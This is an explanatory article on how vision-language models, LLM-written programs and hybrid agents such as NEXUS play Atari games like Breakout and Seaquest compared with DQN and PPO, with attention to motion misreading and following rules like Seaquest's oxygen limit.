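In one Breakout game, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as moving down and right when it was moving down and left, then moved the paddle right five times. It applied the rule that the paddle must return the ball but got the ball's direction wrong. DQN receives four frames so that it can detect direction, and training adjusts its network until it responds to motion in a way that earns points.

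More reasoning didn't reliably help. The judge classified 100 failed turns by GPT-5.4, half with high reasoning effort and half with low. It attributed 66 to a wrong estimate of where things were or how they were moving, and only 15 to bad planning despite a roughly correct estimate.

The models also relied on outdated information. In Freeway, GPT-5.4 described a car as being to the chicken's right after the car had passed to the left. The researchers queried the models again on 28 turns in which a model had made this or a similar error. The models still made such errors in 11 cases when given the full history, but in only 3 when given just the current picture.

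A prompt format that kept the entire conversation caused older Gemini models to repeat themselves. In the second half of its Breakout runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to do nothing for the whole turn 49 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent in the standard format. An agent like DQN can also get stuck, for example in front of a parked car in Freeway, but there the picture stays the same, whereas Gemini kept repeating its choice even as new pictures arrived.

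### Will newer models do better?

The companies behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have since released successors, so the results don't describe the best current models. A short quiz in the same study suggests that the weakness with motion may already have shrunk. Fu and colleagues showed models scenes from ten of the games and asked what was in a picture, how something was moving and what the player should do next. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

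| Model | Objects and positions | Motion | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 65 | 72 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 100 | 69 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 91 | 74 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 88 | 93 | 98 |

Some motion questions had only two possible answers, so a model could get half of those right by guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93 percent, clearly better than the others. But the researchers used it only as a judge, and the quiz doesn't show how well it would play. GPT-5.4 chose the right next action in 94 percent of its answers and still played worse than the specialised agents in most games.

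Unlike DQN in the Frostbite argument, vision-language models can be given a new goal in a sentence. In an earlier version of the test, Fu and colleagues told two models playing Phoenix, a shooting game, that avoiding bombs was the top priority. They then classified 100 of each model's written thoughts. Thoughts focused on survival rose from 19 to 25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 34 to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a model may accept a goal in words without giving it more weight when it plays.

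### Does a 30-second run reach the oxygen limit?

Seaquest is one of the 20 games, but a run is probably too short to test the oxygen rule. The model chooses 300 actions, each lasting three frames, for a total of 900. Fu and colleagues count this as 30 seconds, at 30 frames a second, but the original console draws 60 frames a second, so a run covers only 15 seconds of normal play.

A recorded Seaquest scene in *Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how long the oxygen lasts. The submarine has 93.7 percent of its oxygen left after a dive of 44 decisions. Each decision lasts four frames, so if the tank was full at the start, the dive used 6.3 percent of it in about 176 frames. At that rate, 900 frames would use about a third of a tank. Even 1,800 frames, or 30 seconds at the console's normal speed, would use only about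 two thirds.

The estimate depends on a single scene and would be wrong if the tank was still filling when the dive began. But the margin is large enough that a model starting with a full tank would probably never have to surface for air, so it could ignore the oxygen rule without losing points.

There was only one rule failure, but Fu and colleagues chose games that a person could understand from the rules and a 30-second clip. In such short runs, a model has little opportunity to break a rule whose consequences come later. The study provides good evidence that models misread motion, but little evidence about whether they can follow a rule that requires preparation.

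### Language models that write the player

A language model can also write a program that plays the game, instead of interpreting each picture itself. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, write and revise Python programs for eight games. The programs received labelled objects and their positions from OCAtari. After each trial, the language model revised the code based on what had happened and a comment, such as advice to improve the paddle's position.

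| Player | Median time to reach its best score | Median human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Program written by the language model | 8.3 minutes | 44% |
| DQN | 292 minutes | 72% |
| PPO | 219 minutes | 108% |

The language model's programs reached their best scores far sooner than DQN and PPO did, but those scores were lower. DQN and PPO also received objects instead of pixels, so access to objects doesn't explain the difference in speed. The language model could already write code that predicts where a ball will go, while the networks had to learn this from points.

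A person can read such a program to see what it responds to. The Pong program calculates the ball's path from its position and speed, and a reader can check whether it also uses the opponent's paddle. However, the researchers had already divided the starting program into functions, including one for predicting the ball's path, so the idea of following the ball came partly from them.

Reading a program's code may not show whether it does what its author intended. In one Breakout program, a comment describes looking for gaps in the bricks, but the lines below it shift the paddle by four pixels depending on where the ball is. Someone has to run the program to find out whether this sends the ball into a gap.

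In Seaquest, Nie and colleagues compared revising the program after each decision with revising it after 100 decisions, or less than seven seconds of play. Neither lets the language model see a full oxygen tank run out. If the program handles oxygen correctly, the rule must have come mainly from what the model already knew or from the object labels. Revising after each decision worked better in this game, although it showed the model only about two seconds of play over 30 revisions.

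### Choosing the right goal without reaching it

In another approach, a language-based model sets goals for a learning agent, which chooses the moves. Ma and colleagues used Jev, a model that takes a written description and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. In Seaquest, the description includes the oxygen level and the number of divers on board. The options include diving deeper, collecting a second diver and surfacing with a diver. Because the last option already mentions the diver, Jev doesn't have to infer that surfacing requires one.

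The agent practised basic control for 50,000 steps and then trained for another 50,000 with these goals. It scored 382.7 points with Jev's choices and 345.3 with randomly chosen goals. The difference equals the points for about two sharks, and part of it may have come from an adjustment that favoured goals the agent had completed less often. In Freeway, the agent scored higher with random goals (19.7) than with Jev's choices (17.2).

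The Seaquest score is also too low to show whether the agent managed its oxygen. An agent can score that much by shooting about five sharks with each of its four submarines, without refilling its oxygen.

In Montezuma's Revenge, Jev chose the key as the next goal 481,153 times, and the agent reached it twice. The key made up 77 percent of Jev's choices, so Jev chose about 624,000 goals over 36 million decisions, or one every 58 decisions on average. Reaching the key from the start takes about 70 correct decisions, so even a skilled player would often have needed more time than Jev allowed. The agent completed 0.4 percent of the goals Jev chose, compared with 2 percent of goals chosen at random.

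Jev was right that the player needs the key. It had the rules and a description of the scene, but no record of what the agent could currently do, so it kept choosing the key as the goal when the agent couldn't reach it. An easier landmark on the way to the key would have given the agent something to learn from.

Jev and the vision-language models can identify the right goal and still fail to get the player there, which is almost the reverse of what happens with an agent trained only on points. The specialised agents in AtariBench can reach the goal but can't state a rule. A language model's correct explanation is therefore weak evidence about how it will play, and an agent's inability to explain a rule is no evidence that it ignores the rule when it plays.

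### Written rules with learned skills

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes NEXUS, an agent that combines the two kinds of player. A language model read the Seaquest manual and proposed three skills: fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing. It also wrote a reward for each skill and rules for choosing between them. People checked the results and corrected details such as thresholds and the order of the rules. Separate networks then learned the skills by playing.

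In the simplest version, the rules are short enough to state in full:

1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

A second version uses rules only to determine which skills are allowed, and a network picks one of them. A third has no written rules, so a network chooses from all the skills.

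Ordinary agents trained on the same object information mostly shot enemies. NEXUS rescued more divers and scored more points across six training runs of each method. When Emunds and colleagues removed all enemies without retraining the agents, the two versions with written rules rescued even more divers. The version without written rules was less robust, although its skills had been trained with the same kind of rewards. This is good evidence that the written rules themselves helped the agent adapt.

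The improvement makes sense because an agent following these rules goes for a diver whenever no enemy is near. A network that learned when to fight from the original game may keep choosing to fight even when no enemies are left.

However, the first rule doesn't check whether the submarine has a diver on board. It sends the submarine up whenever oxygen is low, and surfacing without a diver loses a life in the original game. The third rule makes this less likely because the submarine collects divers whenever it can, so it will usually have one by the time it needs air. A researcher could test the agent without that help by removing the divers from the water until the oxygen is almost gone, then letting one appear within reach. The written rules would send the submarine to the surface without collecting the diver.
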